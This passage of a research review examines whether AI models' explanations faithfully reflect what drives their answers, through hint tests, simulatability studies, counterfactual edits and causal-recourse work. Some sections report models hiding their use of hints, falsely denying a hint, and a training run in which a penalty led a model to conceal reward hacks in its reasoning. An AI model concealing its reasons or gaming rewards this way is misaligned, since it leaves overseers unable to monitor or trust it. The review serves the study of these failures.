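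The researchers then give both texts to the model being explained. The difference between its outputs is the exact effect of the change within this artificial world. An earlier benchmark, CEBaB, used short restaurant reviews edited by people, and its reference effects were only approximate. The new texts are also much longer, and each causal structure has at least eight concepts, compared with four in CEBaB.

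Toker and colleagues used these pairs to test eight methods of estimating how much each concept influences a model, on five models. They did not test explanations that models write about themselves. Matching methods did best. To estimate the effect of changing a concept in a text, these methods search existing texts for the most similar one with the concept's new value, then compare the model's outputs for both texts. The most accurate version judged similarity with a separate network trained on the same prediction task. Its average error was 0.34, where 0 is perfect, and it scored 0.74 out of 1 for putting effects in the right order.

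Asking a language model to edit the text, which had beaten matching on CEBaB, gave an error of 0.55 and an ordering score of 0.49. The researchers' explanation is that language models imitate human editors well, which helps when human edits are the standard, but a human edit may differ from what the causal structure would have produced.

This is a reason to check a language model's edits before relying on them, but it does not directly undermine the work of Matton and colleagues, who also use a language model to edit texts. They study the effect of changing one concept while everything else stays the same, whereas the pairs in *LIBERTy* let the change affect other concepts. The causal structures in *LIBERTy* are plausible simplifications, so a method that does well there may do worse on texts that people wrote. Even the best method was less accurate for GPT-4o (ordering score 0.70) than for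 a much smaller model trained on the generated texts (0.88).

### Hints

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering. Researchers most often use hints to test whether the model names, in that chain of thought, what its answer depended on. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favors an option it didn't choose, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

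Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reported that reasoning models often used such hints without saying so. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes cases in which models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" although the hint had influenced their answers. This is worse than an omission because the statement is false. Reasoning models may still do better than ordinary ones. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, but it covered only one type of hint and one set of questions.

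Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have drawn too strong a conclusion from hint tests, because every explanation must leave something out and an incomplete one may still be faithful. They repeated the hint test on three small models and, like earlier researchers, found that at least 80% of the relevant explanations did not mention the hint. They then examined those explanations in other ways.

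One check replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots to see whether the answer changes. In many settings, it changed for more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful explanations, and in one setting for up to 60%. This is evidence that the written reasoning contributed to those answers, but it does not show that the reasoning disclosed the hint's influence. A model could respond to the hint by writing a one-sided argument for option B and then follow that argument. Replacing the argument would change the answer, but someone reading it would still not know that the hint had prompted it.

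Another test is to generate many explanations for the same question and check whether at least one mentions the hint. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one did rose to almost 90% for one model after 16 attempts, but stayed below 50% for the other two. When the hint was in the prompt's formatting, extra attempts made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise to mean that the model can report the hint but often leaves it out for brevity.

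However, the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of attempts even if the model's habits stay the same. If each explanation independently has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is

1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

Someone who reads a single explanation would still see the hint only 13% of the time.

An omission makes an explanation counterfactually unfaithful only if the explanation implies that the omitted factor made no difference. A chain of thought that works through the question and concludes "therefore the answer is B" suggests that the question alone led to B. In these tests that is false, because the model gave a different answer without the hint. Zaman and Srivastava are right that silence about a hint does not prove the rest of the reasoning false, but it can still mislead a reader about what changed the answer. *Lie to Me* mentions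 related work that separates faithfulness from "monitorability", because a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits key factors.

### Training can change what models mention

Developers can also affect how much a model mentions, sometimes by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for "reward hacks" (ways to get a good score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

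During training, words associated with such hacks became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features typical of hacking became 26% more common in its solutions, according to the report as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, hacking-related language stayed about as frequent, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the first run.

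Anyone who had looked only at the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts at the end of training, so its reasoning was still of some use, but it had become a worse guide to the model's behavior. Rewarding models for mentioning hints might cause the opposite problem. Zaman and Srivastava worry that developers will train models to mention hints rather than to report what their answers depend on. A model could learn to acknowledge every hint, including those it ignored, and do very well on a test that covers only hints that changed the answer.

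### Mentioned, but misdescribed

The main objection to all these tests is that an explanation can mention the right factor but misstate its effect. Suppose GPT-3.5 had written that the nursing candidate's gender "counted slightly against her", when in the experiment being a woman was a large advantage. A test that only checks whether the explanation mentions gender would count it as faithful.

Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that their correlation has the same weakness, since an illogical explanation that contained the right words would not lower it. Their measure of impact also leaves out the direction of the change, so an insertion that raises the probability of pneumonia from 50% to 80% has the same impact as one that lowers it to 20%.

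Matton and colleagues go further by having GPT-4o judge whether an explanation implies that a concept had an effect, so a statement such as "I ignored the candidates' genders" should not count in the model's favor. But the judgment is still yes or no, so age gets the same score whether every explanation describes it as a minor consideration or a decisive one.

Some tests do examine what an explanation says about a factor. Atanasova and colleagues turned explanations back into inputs. In one case, a model answered that a sentence did not imply that some people were having a chat, and gave the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." When the researchers gave it only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered that the first did imply the second. The explanation had mentioned the relevant facts but was wrong about how the model connected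 them.

They ran a similar test on questions that ask which of two sentences violates common sense. They replaced the sensible sentence with the model's explanation, which should have left the answer unchanged, but the answer changed in 23% to 40% of cases, depending on the model. The test works only when explanations follow a predictable format, and they could not construct a version for their third task.

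Mention tests are therefore better at exposing faulty explanations than at confirming good ones. If an explanation never mentions gender although gender changes the answer, a reader has reason to distrust it. If it does mention gender, someone still has to check whether it gets the direction and size of the effect right, for example by testing whether its readers can predict the model's answers to other questions.

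## Do explanations help observers predict what a model would have done?

Checking which factors an explanation mentions tests only a small part of what it implies. A second family of tests covers more by having an observer read the explanation and predict how the model would answer a changed input. Researchers then compare the prediction with the model's actual answer. An explanation's simulatability is how well it lets an observer make such predictions.

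### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to explanations that language models write in ordinary language. In its main example, a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. Anyone who believes the explanation will expect the model to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" too. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled them about how the model works, even though both answers are right.

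They gave each explanation two scores:

precision = the share of observers' predictions that match the model's actual answers

generality = 1 − the average similarity between the changed inputs that the explanation covers

Suppose observers use the eagle explanation to predict that the model will say sparrows, pigeons, penguins and ostriches can all fly, but the model says only sparrows and pigeons can. The precision is 0.5, because two of the four predictions are correct. A question about bats would not count, because the explanation implies nothing about them. Generality is higher when an explanation covers more varied questions, so "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork".

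Precision uses the same formula as counterfactual faithfulness, but observers decide what the explanation implies, and they often disagree. For example, one model compared average lifespans to explain why monkeys do not outlive humans, and annotators could not agree whether this implied anything about turtles and sharks. Chen and colleagues therefore told annotators to predict an answer only if the explanation logically entailed one, and to fill any gaps with their own common sense, but agreement was still only moderate.

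One study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and prompted language models to write ten related questions for each explanation. Precision, the share of predictions based on the explanations that matched the model's actual answers, was between 77% and 84%, compared with about 50% for guessing. GPT-4 said it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork, but it answered "no" when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there.

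People's ratings of how plausible the explanations were had almost no relationship with precision (a correlation of 0.02). Noisy ratings alone cannot account for this, because different people's plausibility ratings had a correlation of 0.38 with each other. Chen and colleagues concluded that training models to produce explanations people like may not make those explanations any better for predicting what the model would do.

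### Summaries and medical suggestions

Observers can predict a yes-or-no answer exactly, but not the wording of a summary. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore split each explanation into separate points and counted how many reappeared in the model's output for a changed input.

The researchers tested this on news summaries and answers to patients' medical questions. In one medical example, a patient had a runny nose and frequent sneezing for over three months. The explanation recommended an endoscopy or scan, a test for bacteria, and rinsing the nose with salt water. When another patient described the same symptoms, the model's answer repeated only the rinse, one of the three recommendations, so the precision was 1/3.

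Human annotators found a precision of 0.81 to 0.89 for GPT-4 Turbo's explanations of its summaries, depending on whether it wrote the explanation before or after the summary, but only 0.51 to 0.59 for explanations of its medical suggestions. Three other models showed the same pattern in a larger automated test. The researchers suggest that models may be better at explaining how they apply a skill, such as summarizing, than how they use stored medical knowledge.

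But the medical scores are less reliable than the others. GPT-4 Turbo also split the explanations, and it got only 57% of the medical ones right, compared with 96% for news. The method also assumes that the same symptoms should lead to the same advice, which is often wrong. Limpijankit and colleagues themselves describe someone with chest pain during exercise who adds that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement. The person still has chest pain, but a sensible answer would now be about the supplement. A low score in such a case would not mean that the first explanation was false.

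The high scores for summaries may overstate how much the explanations helped, because most people would expect a news summary to include the main event without reading any explanation.

### How much does the explanation add?

To measure how much an explanation helps, researchers need to compare how well observers predict a model's behavior with and without it. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues made this comparison for 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.

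The researchers also chose a predictive test because tests that plant a misleading hint only work if the model follows the hint, and newer models do so less often. Such tests may find fewer failures even if explanations have not improved.

In the new test, a model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer but not the explanation. It predicts how the first model will answer a similar question about another patient. It then makes the prediction again with the explanation. The researchers call their score normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

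NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, then

NSG = (0.86 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30

The explanations cut the predictor's error rate from 20% to 14%, removing 30% of its errors, for a score of 0.30. The same 0.06 rise in accuracy from a starting point of 0.50 would give a score of only 0.12, because there were more errors to remove. A score of 0 means the explanations did not help, and a negative score means they made the predictions worse.

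The researchers avoided inventing changed inputs where they could, because changing one fact at a time can produce impossible cases. When they applied the concept-editing method of Matton and colleagues to breast cancer records, it produced a patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. So they looked in the same dataset for another record that differed in at most two facts. Five of their seven datasets contain records of real people, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income and bank marketing. The other two are a synthetic set of employee records and computer-generated dilemmas about self-driving cars. They took 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset, or 7,000 in all.

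Every model's explanations helped. NSG ranged from 11% to 37%, averaged over five predictors.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B (lowest) | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B (highest) | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |

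The smallest models gave the least useful explanations. Beyond a modest size, larger models were not clearly better, and a small model had the highest score.

No explanation could have brought the score to 100%, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. The researchers estimated the best possible score for two models by assuming that a predictor always knew the model's most common answer. That ceiling was 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, while the actual scores were about 35%. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the remaining errors.

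NSG also varied widely by subject. It was 43% for the diabetes questions but 6% for the self-driving car dilemmas, where some models' explanations made observers' predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B's NSG on the dilemmas was −30%.

The predictors in this study were all language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar comparison of predictions made with and without explanations, but it used human observers as well as language models. According to Mayne and colleagues, its results were also positive.

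### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors make the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in about 6% to 9% of cases for the larger and commercial models they examined, and in 13% to 15% for two very small ones.

One example is a dilemma about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. It can continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue, explaining that the car should not actively swerve into pedestrians. When the researchers put the women in the car and the men on the crossing, both models chose to swerve. In both versions they chose the option that killed the men, although neither explanation gave sex as a reason.

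In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married and worked as an executive earned more than $50,000 a year. Its explanation gave her occupation as the main reason and mentioned neither her race nor her marital status. It then predicted that an otherwise identical woman who was Black and divorced did not earn more than $50,000. Because race and marital status changed together, this pair doesn't show which of them affected the prediction.

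The wider pattern on the income questions gives little support to the idea that the models were hiding social bias, although such cases might suggest it. Explanations were more often highly misleading when a person's education or occupation changed, while changing race, sex or age made almost no difference. The researchers think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the facts most relevant to the task.

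The term "highly misleading" is also a little too strong. The definition counts every case where all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation, even if they would have been wrong without it. The count is still useful because averages can hide these cases. An explanation method can remove a third of all prediction errors and still leave a doctor with a confident false expectation about one patient in fifteen.

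### Where does the gain come from?

An explanation could improve predictions just by providing useful information about heart disease, without revealing anything about the model that wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from a different family.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations |
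|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations consistently helped observers predict their behavior better than other models' explanations did, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. But other models' explanations provided about nine-tenths as much improvement, so most of the improvement does not depend on a model's knowledge of itself.

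One pair of explanations gives an example of the remaining tenth. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had been there for less than three years, while Sonnet's emphasized that her salary was low for someone of her age and education. The changed record described an employee with a higher degree and three to five years at the company. For this record, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors were right about each model's new prediction when they had that model's explanation, and wrong when they had the other model's.

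Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence that models have privileged access to their own decision-making. A less demanding interpretation is that a model's predictions and explanations draw on the same learned associations. A model that has learned to associate short service with resignations will probably rely on that association when it predicts and mention it when asked to explain. Its explanation would then fit its behavior better than another model's would, even if it had no access to how it reached that particular answer.

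Part of the gain also came from correcting the predictors' bias toward expecting a changed record to change the model's answer. When the answer had stayed the same, predictors without an explanation wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the predictor. With the explanation, they did so in 12% to 20% of cases. A persuasive explanation of the first answer might reduce this error simply by making that answer seem secure. The two strongest predictors were less biased to begin with, and explanations raised their accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

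Hong and Roth (2026) found a similar mixture of general and model-specific information when they compared several kinds of explanation in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and a predictor tried to give each model's exact answer to another question about the same passage. Some explanations were rationales, which the models wrote themselves. Others were feature attributions, which identify the parts of the passage that most affected the answer when software altered them.

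| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Most influential words | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Most influential evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Rationale written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Most influential sentences, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Explanations made of isolated words barely improved predictions, and more fluent wording did not help. Step-by-step reasoning helped by far the most, but most of its benefit remained when Hong and Roth used one model's reasoning to predict the other models' answers. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average.

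The test probably favored reasoning because both questions were about the same passage, so reasoning about the first could partly answer the second. Mayne and colleagues found the opposite result in the Qwen 3 models, whose short final explanations were better for prediction than their reasoning, which was about five times as long.

Information about the passage can also cause a predictor to guess wrong. One model's reasoning indicated that El Temür had supposedly poisoned Kusala after a banquet with Tugh Temür. The second question asked who was thought to have killed Tugh Temür. Because the reasoning named Kusala as the victim, the predictor expected the model to identify the error in the question and decline to answer. The model instead answered "El Temür", which the predictor had guessed before seeing the reasoning.

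### Useful but unfaithful, faithful but useless

An unfaithful explanation could reach an NSG of 1, the score Mayne and colleagues describe as perfectly faithful. The bank in the Shapley example decides on income alone, in a town where income and postcode always go together. If the bank says it approved an applicant because of their postcode, an observer who believes this will correctly predict the decision for every real applicant in town. Only an artificial case, such as a form with a mistyped postcode, would show that the explanation is false.

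This is a drawback of taking changed inputs from real data. Real records avoid impossible patients, but they also leave out the combinations needed to tell a real reason from something that merely accompanies it. Allowing only two facts to differ does not solve the problem here, because income and postcode can still differ together. A thorough test would use both real records and deliberate edits.

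A faithful explanation can also fail to improve an observer's predictions. If an observer already knows that the bank refuses everyone with a low income, a truthful explanation of that rule does not make their predictions more accurate. Chen and colleagues give the more extreme example of a complete list of a model's internal weights. The list is perfectly faithful because it determines everything the model does, but no person could use it to predict an answer.

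Some truthful explanations even imply that a model's choice can't be predicted. In one dilemma where either choice would kill five people, GPT-5.2 explained that it had picked its answer arbitrarily. If that was true, nobody could reliably predict its choice in a similar case, and the explanation would get no credit for helping people predict it. To check whether the choice was arbitrary, the researchers would have had to ask the question many times and see whether the answers varied.

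Simulatability therefore depends on the observer and the choice of inputs as well as on the explanation. A gain in the observer's accuracy is good evidence that an explanation is useful to that kind of observer. It is stronger evidence that the explanation is faithful if the observer already knows the subject, other models' explanations help less, and the changed inputs separate facts that usually occur together.

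### Can models state their own counterfactuals?

Researchers can do without an observer by asking the model to edit an input so that its answer would change. They then give the model the edited input and check whether its answer changes.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tried this with seven models. One problem described a box that holds 2 pounds of jelly beans. Someone adds enough brownies to triple the weight, then 2 more pounds of jelly beans, then enough gummy worms to double the total. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 16. Asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, it changed the first 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, but the model answered 26.

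When the models edited a sentence from a movie review to change their own judgment of whether it was positive, the edits produced the requested answer in 42% to 99% of cases. For math problems, the edits did so in 0% to 13% of cases. Weak arithmetic partly explains the math result. The edit has to lead to an exact number, so a model that miscalculates may fail even if it correctly identifies which quantities matter.

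The earlier conversation also affected the results. Mistral Small never gave the answer its revision was meant to produce when it was given only the revised math problem, but it did so 86% of the time when the request for that answer was still in the context. The model was probably copying the number from the conversation, so a test of this kind should check the edit in a new conversation.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found that larger models were much better at editing a text so that their own judgment of it reversed. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on movie reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. On the reviews, the edits succeeded 4% of the time for the smallest Llama model and 89% of the time for the largest. Across all the tests, the success rate rose by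 about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked a model to list the words responsible for its judgment and then change only those. The resulting edits were usually smaller and overlapped more with the words that people had marked as important, but they did not reverse the judgment more reliably. The researchers conclude that this kind of prompt can make explanations look better without making them more faithful.

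Reversing a judgment is a fairly easy test for a capable model. If the model replaces "dull, predictable" with "engaging, enjoyable" in a review, almost any system will change its verdict, so success requires little knowledge of how this particular model works. Finding the smallest change that would reverse the verdict requires much more of that knowledge, and even leading models usually failed to do it in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*.

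### Predicting the effects of edits

In most of these studies, the researchers decided in advance which questions and answers to examine. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, wanted to study unexpected behavior whose causes nobody knew beforehand. In research for a fellowship program at Anthropic, they built an automated system called CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It works in four steps:

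1. It runs the model under study on a set of prompts and collects 30 responses to each.
2. An investigator model reads the responses and flags unexpected behavior.
3. An AI agent runs 5 to 15 experiments to explain each behavior. In each experiment, it edits the prompt, collects new responses, and measures how much more or less often the behavior occurs.
4. An independent judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

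In one case, a Gemma model made a mistake in code that generates random numbers. The agent attributed the mistake to misleading parameter names. If that is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the mistake, and an experiment can test this.

Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured results of the edits, because many of the agent's explanations probably leave out details or are partly wrong. Collecting 30 responses makes these results less affected by chance than comparing two single answers would.

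They used the results to evaluate interpretability tools, which researchers use to study what happens inside a model. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8 in the main experiments, read the transcript of a conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change the model's behavior. It then estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also make five queries to a tool that reads the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. The team tested three such tools:

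- an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about the activations
- a natural-language autoencoder, which turns activations into a written description
- a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a small number of active features

Predictors with any of the tools did no better than those that only read the transcript. This held for two models under study, three families of predictor, and various attempts to get the predictors to use the tools better.

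The tools sometimes provided relevant information. For the random-number mistake, the natural-language autoencoder described the model as probably generating a whole number between a minimum and a maximum, which helped the predictor identify the parameter names as the cause. In other cases, the tools' output was irrelevant or misled the predictor. The output usually described both the prompt feature and the behavior, which the predictor could already see in the transcript, but almost never stated whether one caused the other.

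Karvonen and colleagues note several limits to this result. Their test covers cases where anyone can find the answer by editing the prompt and running the model again, but Anthropic mainly uses such tools where that check isn't available. Most of the behaviors they tested were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a short story. More sophisticated behavior, such as writing code to fool a grader, may leave clearer traces in the activations. Researchers also often use the tools to find out what a model believed at the time, rather than what it would have done after an edit.

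The team acknowledges that the last of these limits is weaker than it looks. For example, a tool might suggest that a model considered it legitimate to bypass a permission check. That is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check if it had considered doing so illegitimate, which is a counterfactual claim. The team therefore recommends treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until experiments confirm them.

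The same data can also be used to train models. Karvonen and colleagues showed two Qwen models transcripts of their own conversations and trained them to judge whether particular edits would have changed their behavior. Both improved substantially on unseen cases, including some from a different source of transcripts. They also became much better at judging whether removing a planted hint would change their answer, although the training had included no hints. Earlier training of this kind had carried over only to similar cases, such as from one hint format to another.

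The models may have improved by learning which kinds of edits tend to matter, as an outside observer could, rather than by learning to inspect their own workings. A correct answer is still useful to someone who wants to know whether a particular change would alter the result, but it is not yet a better explanation. When the team trained models to write open-ended explanations of their own behavior, the results were weaker and mixed.

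## Does a faithful explanation show what causes the outcome in the world?

An explanation can be faithful to an AI system and still leave someone with a false belief about the world. For example, a hospital system might flag a patient as being at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. An explanation tool might correctly identify low blood pressure as the main reason, because the system would not have flagged the patient if the reading had been normal. But a doctor can't conclude from this that low blood pressure causes sepsis, since sepsis makes blood pressure fall. A drug that raised the patient's blood pressure might lower the predicted risk, but it would not remove the infection.

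The case comes from *Causality in Explainable AI* by CHAI, a British research group that works on AI in healthcare. CHAI worries about how naturally doctors fit such an explanation into a clinical story. In its version, the doctor gets the direction of causation right and concludes that sepsis has lowered the patient's blood pressure. Even this conclusion goes beyond the explanation, which covers only how the model used the blood pressure reading. The patient's blood pressure might be low for another reason, such as medication.

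CHAI also describes a model that correctly classified two brain scans as cancerous. An explanation tool highlighted an area that largely coincided with the tumor in one scan, but highlighted the eyeball in the other. The eyeball caused the classification but obviously didn't cause the tumor, so this explanation is unlikely to mislead a doctor. The blood pressure explanation is riskier because it suggests a cause that a doctor might believe.

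### Mistakes about the model and mistakes about the world

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) divides explanations into four types, based on whether they identify a cause of the model's output or only something that correlates with it, and whether people take them to be about the model or the world.

| | Taken to be about the model | Taken to be about the world |
|---|---|---|
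| Real cause of the output | Type 1: correct | Type 3: wrongly implies that the same thing causes the real outcome |
| Only a correlation | Type 2: wrongly presents the correlation as a cause of the output | Type 4: wrongly presents the correlation as an explanation of real events |

The sepsis explanation is Type 1 if the doctor takes it to mean that the blood pressure reading triggered the alert, and Type 3 if the doctor concludes that low blood pressure caused the sepsis. Afroogh and colleagues mention a case that fits Type 2, in which an explanation made a criminal justice model seem to depend on race. The model probably depended on age, which correlated with race in the data. Anyone who then concluded that race causes crime would make a Type 4 mistake.

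Testing for counterfactual faithfulness can expose the mistake about race, because changing only the recorded race would leave the model's output the same. It can't expose a Type 3 mistake, because what the explanation implies about the model is true. The table leaves out explanations that are right about both the model and the world, such as "because the patient smokes" in the case of the invented X-ray system. But we know from medical research, not from the system's explanation, that smoking causes cancer.

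An input can affect a model's output without being correlated with the real outcome. Afroogh and colleagues call such inputs suppressor variables. For example, suppose a blood-testing machine reads too high on some days, and a model corrects for this by subtracting the machine's error. The model reports a disease if the corrected level is above 10. A patient has a reading of 12 on a day when the error is 3, so the corrected level is 9 and the model reports no disease. If the machine had given the same reading with no error, the model would have reported the disease. The error is therefore a reason for the model's output, although it has nothing to do with whether a patient is ill.

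Afroogh and colleagues themselves sometimes confuse what a model relies on with what matters in the world. They describe a language model that assigned scanning protocols to brain-imaging requests, and a tool meant to highlight the words the model relied on. Removing the highlighted words made the model perform much worse, but experts found that the highlighting often missed the medically decisive terms. The paper concludes that the highlighting frequently misrepresented the model's reasoning, but the removal test suggests that the highlighting may have been accurate and the model may have relied on the wrong words.

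### Do explanations change what people believe about causes?

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, ran two online experiments to find out whether people make the Type 3 mistake. Participants in the UK and Ireland read that their friend Tom wanted a higher salary and had asked for their advice. They then considered nine factors, which the researchers had chosen to differ in how they relate to salary:

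- Education and working in the public or private sector plausibly affect salary.
- Owning an office plant or a smart watch seems irrelevant.
- Expensive clothes, expensive haircuts and renting a penthouse are more likely to be effects of a high salary than causes of one.
- The remaining factors were hours of sleep and going skiing several times a year.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly divided 93 people into three groups. The control group (30 people) read nothing about AI. The prediction group (31) read that an AI system had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000, a figure close to the UK median. The explanation group (32) read the same prediction and a counterfactual explanation for each factor. For example, they read that if Tom had owned an office plant, the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000.

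All participants answered three questions about each factor on a scale from 0 to 100: whether they would expect employees with this factor to have higher salaries, how confident they were in that answer, and whether they would recommend that Tom adopt the factor to try to increase his salary. The last question measured causal belief, because someone might well think that renting a penthouse is a sign of a high salary without recommending it as a way to get one.

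The explanation group gave significantly stronger recommendations than the control group or the prediction group (p < 0.001 for both, where p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance). The control and prediction groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.74).

Learning about the AI system and its prediction changed answers to the first question (p = 0.03), but the explanations made no significant further difference (p = 0.36). The explanations therefore seem to have affected people's beliefs about what would happen if Tom bought an office plant. The explanation group did not recommend plants merely because they had come to see them as a better sign of a high salary. The groups' recommendations differed significantly for every factor except education and sector, perhaps because people already rated those two highly.

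The second experiment repeated the first with 271 people and tested a correction. Three of the six groups also saw a note, first on its own page and again before the questions. The control group's note stated that correlation does not imply causation. The prediction group's note explained that AI systems learn correlations, so the factors they use do not necessarily cause higher salaries. The explanation group's note added that the system's explanations also described these correlations, not what causes higher salaries.

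As before, people who saw explanations without the note gave the strongest recommendations. With the note, their recommendations were significantly weaker (p = 0.01) and did not differ significantly from those of people who had seen only the prediction. The note had no significant effect on any other answers.

This is good evidence that a true statement about a model can change people's beliefs about the world, and that a short warning helps. But the warning may not remove the whole effect of the AI system, because in the second experiment the prediction alone also made a significant difference to recommendations (p = 0.02). The explanation group's note was also the longest, so we don't know which part of it worked.

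The explanations were invented, and every one implied that the factor would help. Some participants may have taken them as the system's advice to Tom. Tešić and Hahn expect explanations to influence people at least as much on unfamiliar topics, where their own beliefs are weaker. That would matter for patients reading about a diagnosis, but these experiments covered only salaries.

### Advice on getting a different decision

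Mistaking how a model works for how the world works does harm when people act on an explanation. "Algorithmic recourse" refers to the actions a person can take to reverse an unfavorable decision by an AI system. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that a counterfactual explanation shows people what would have to be different to get a better decision, but not which actions would bring about that change.

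Karimi and colleagues gave an earlier version of Beckers's loan example. In their version, an applicant needs a raise of only $10,000 because their savings would grow with their salary. The nearest counterfactual keeps the salary the same and adds $5,000 to the applicant's bank balance. Karimi and colleagues measured effort by dividing each change by the range of that variable in the data. By this measure, following the counterfactual takes about twice as much effort as getting the raise. A real applicant might find it easier to save than to get a raise, but they could not learn from the counterfactual alone that a $10,000 raise would be enough.

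In other cases, the advice fails completely. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that approves a loan if income exceeds spending by at least 1 unit. Let one unit be $1,000 a month. An applicant earns $1,000 and spends $500, so the gap is $500 and the lender refuses. The obvious advice is to earn $500 more. This works only if spending stays the same, and people who earn more often spend more. If the applicant spends a share α of any extra income, the raise they need is

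$500 / (1 − α)

| Share of extra income spent | Gap after a $500 raise | Raise needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $500 |
| 50% | $750 | $1,000 |
| 80% | $600 | $2,500 |
| 100% | $500 | No raise is enough |

The statement "With an income of $1,500 and spending of $500, you would have got the loan" is true in every row. The lender uses the same rule throughout, and only the applicant's behavior differs.

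Karimi and colleagues proved that a person who makes the changes in a counterfactual explanation is guaranteed to reach the situation it describes only if the inputs they change do not affect any of the system's other inputs. Otherwise, the person would have to prevent those effects, for example by refusing to spend any of the raise.

They also tested their approach on German credit data. A model had classified a 32-year-old man as a risky customer for a loan of $1,938 over 24 months. The nearest counterfactual required him to be 38, which meant waiting six years. Their method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. Across 50 people, recommendations from counterfactual explanations required 39% more effort on average than their method's for one type of model and 65% more for another. These figures depend on their measure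 of effort and on causal relationships estimated from the data, and no real borrowers tried the advice.

### Why causal knowledge may still not be enough

Advice on how to change an outcome requires knowing what causes it. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that the true causal model is generally unknown in practice. Plečko and colleagues give an example where even unlimited data of the usual kinds would not help.

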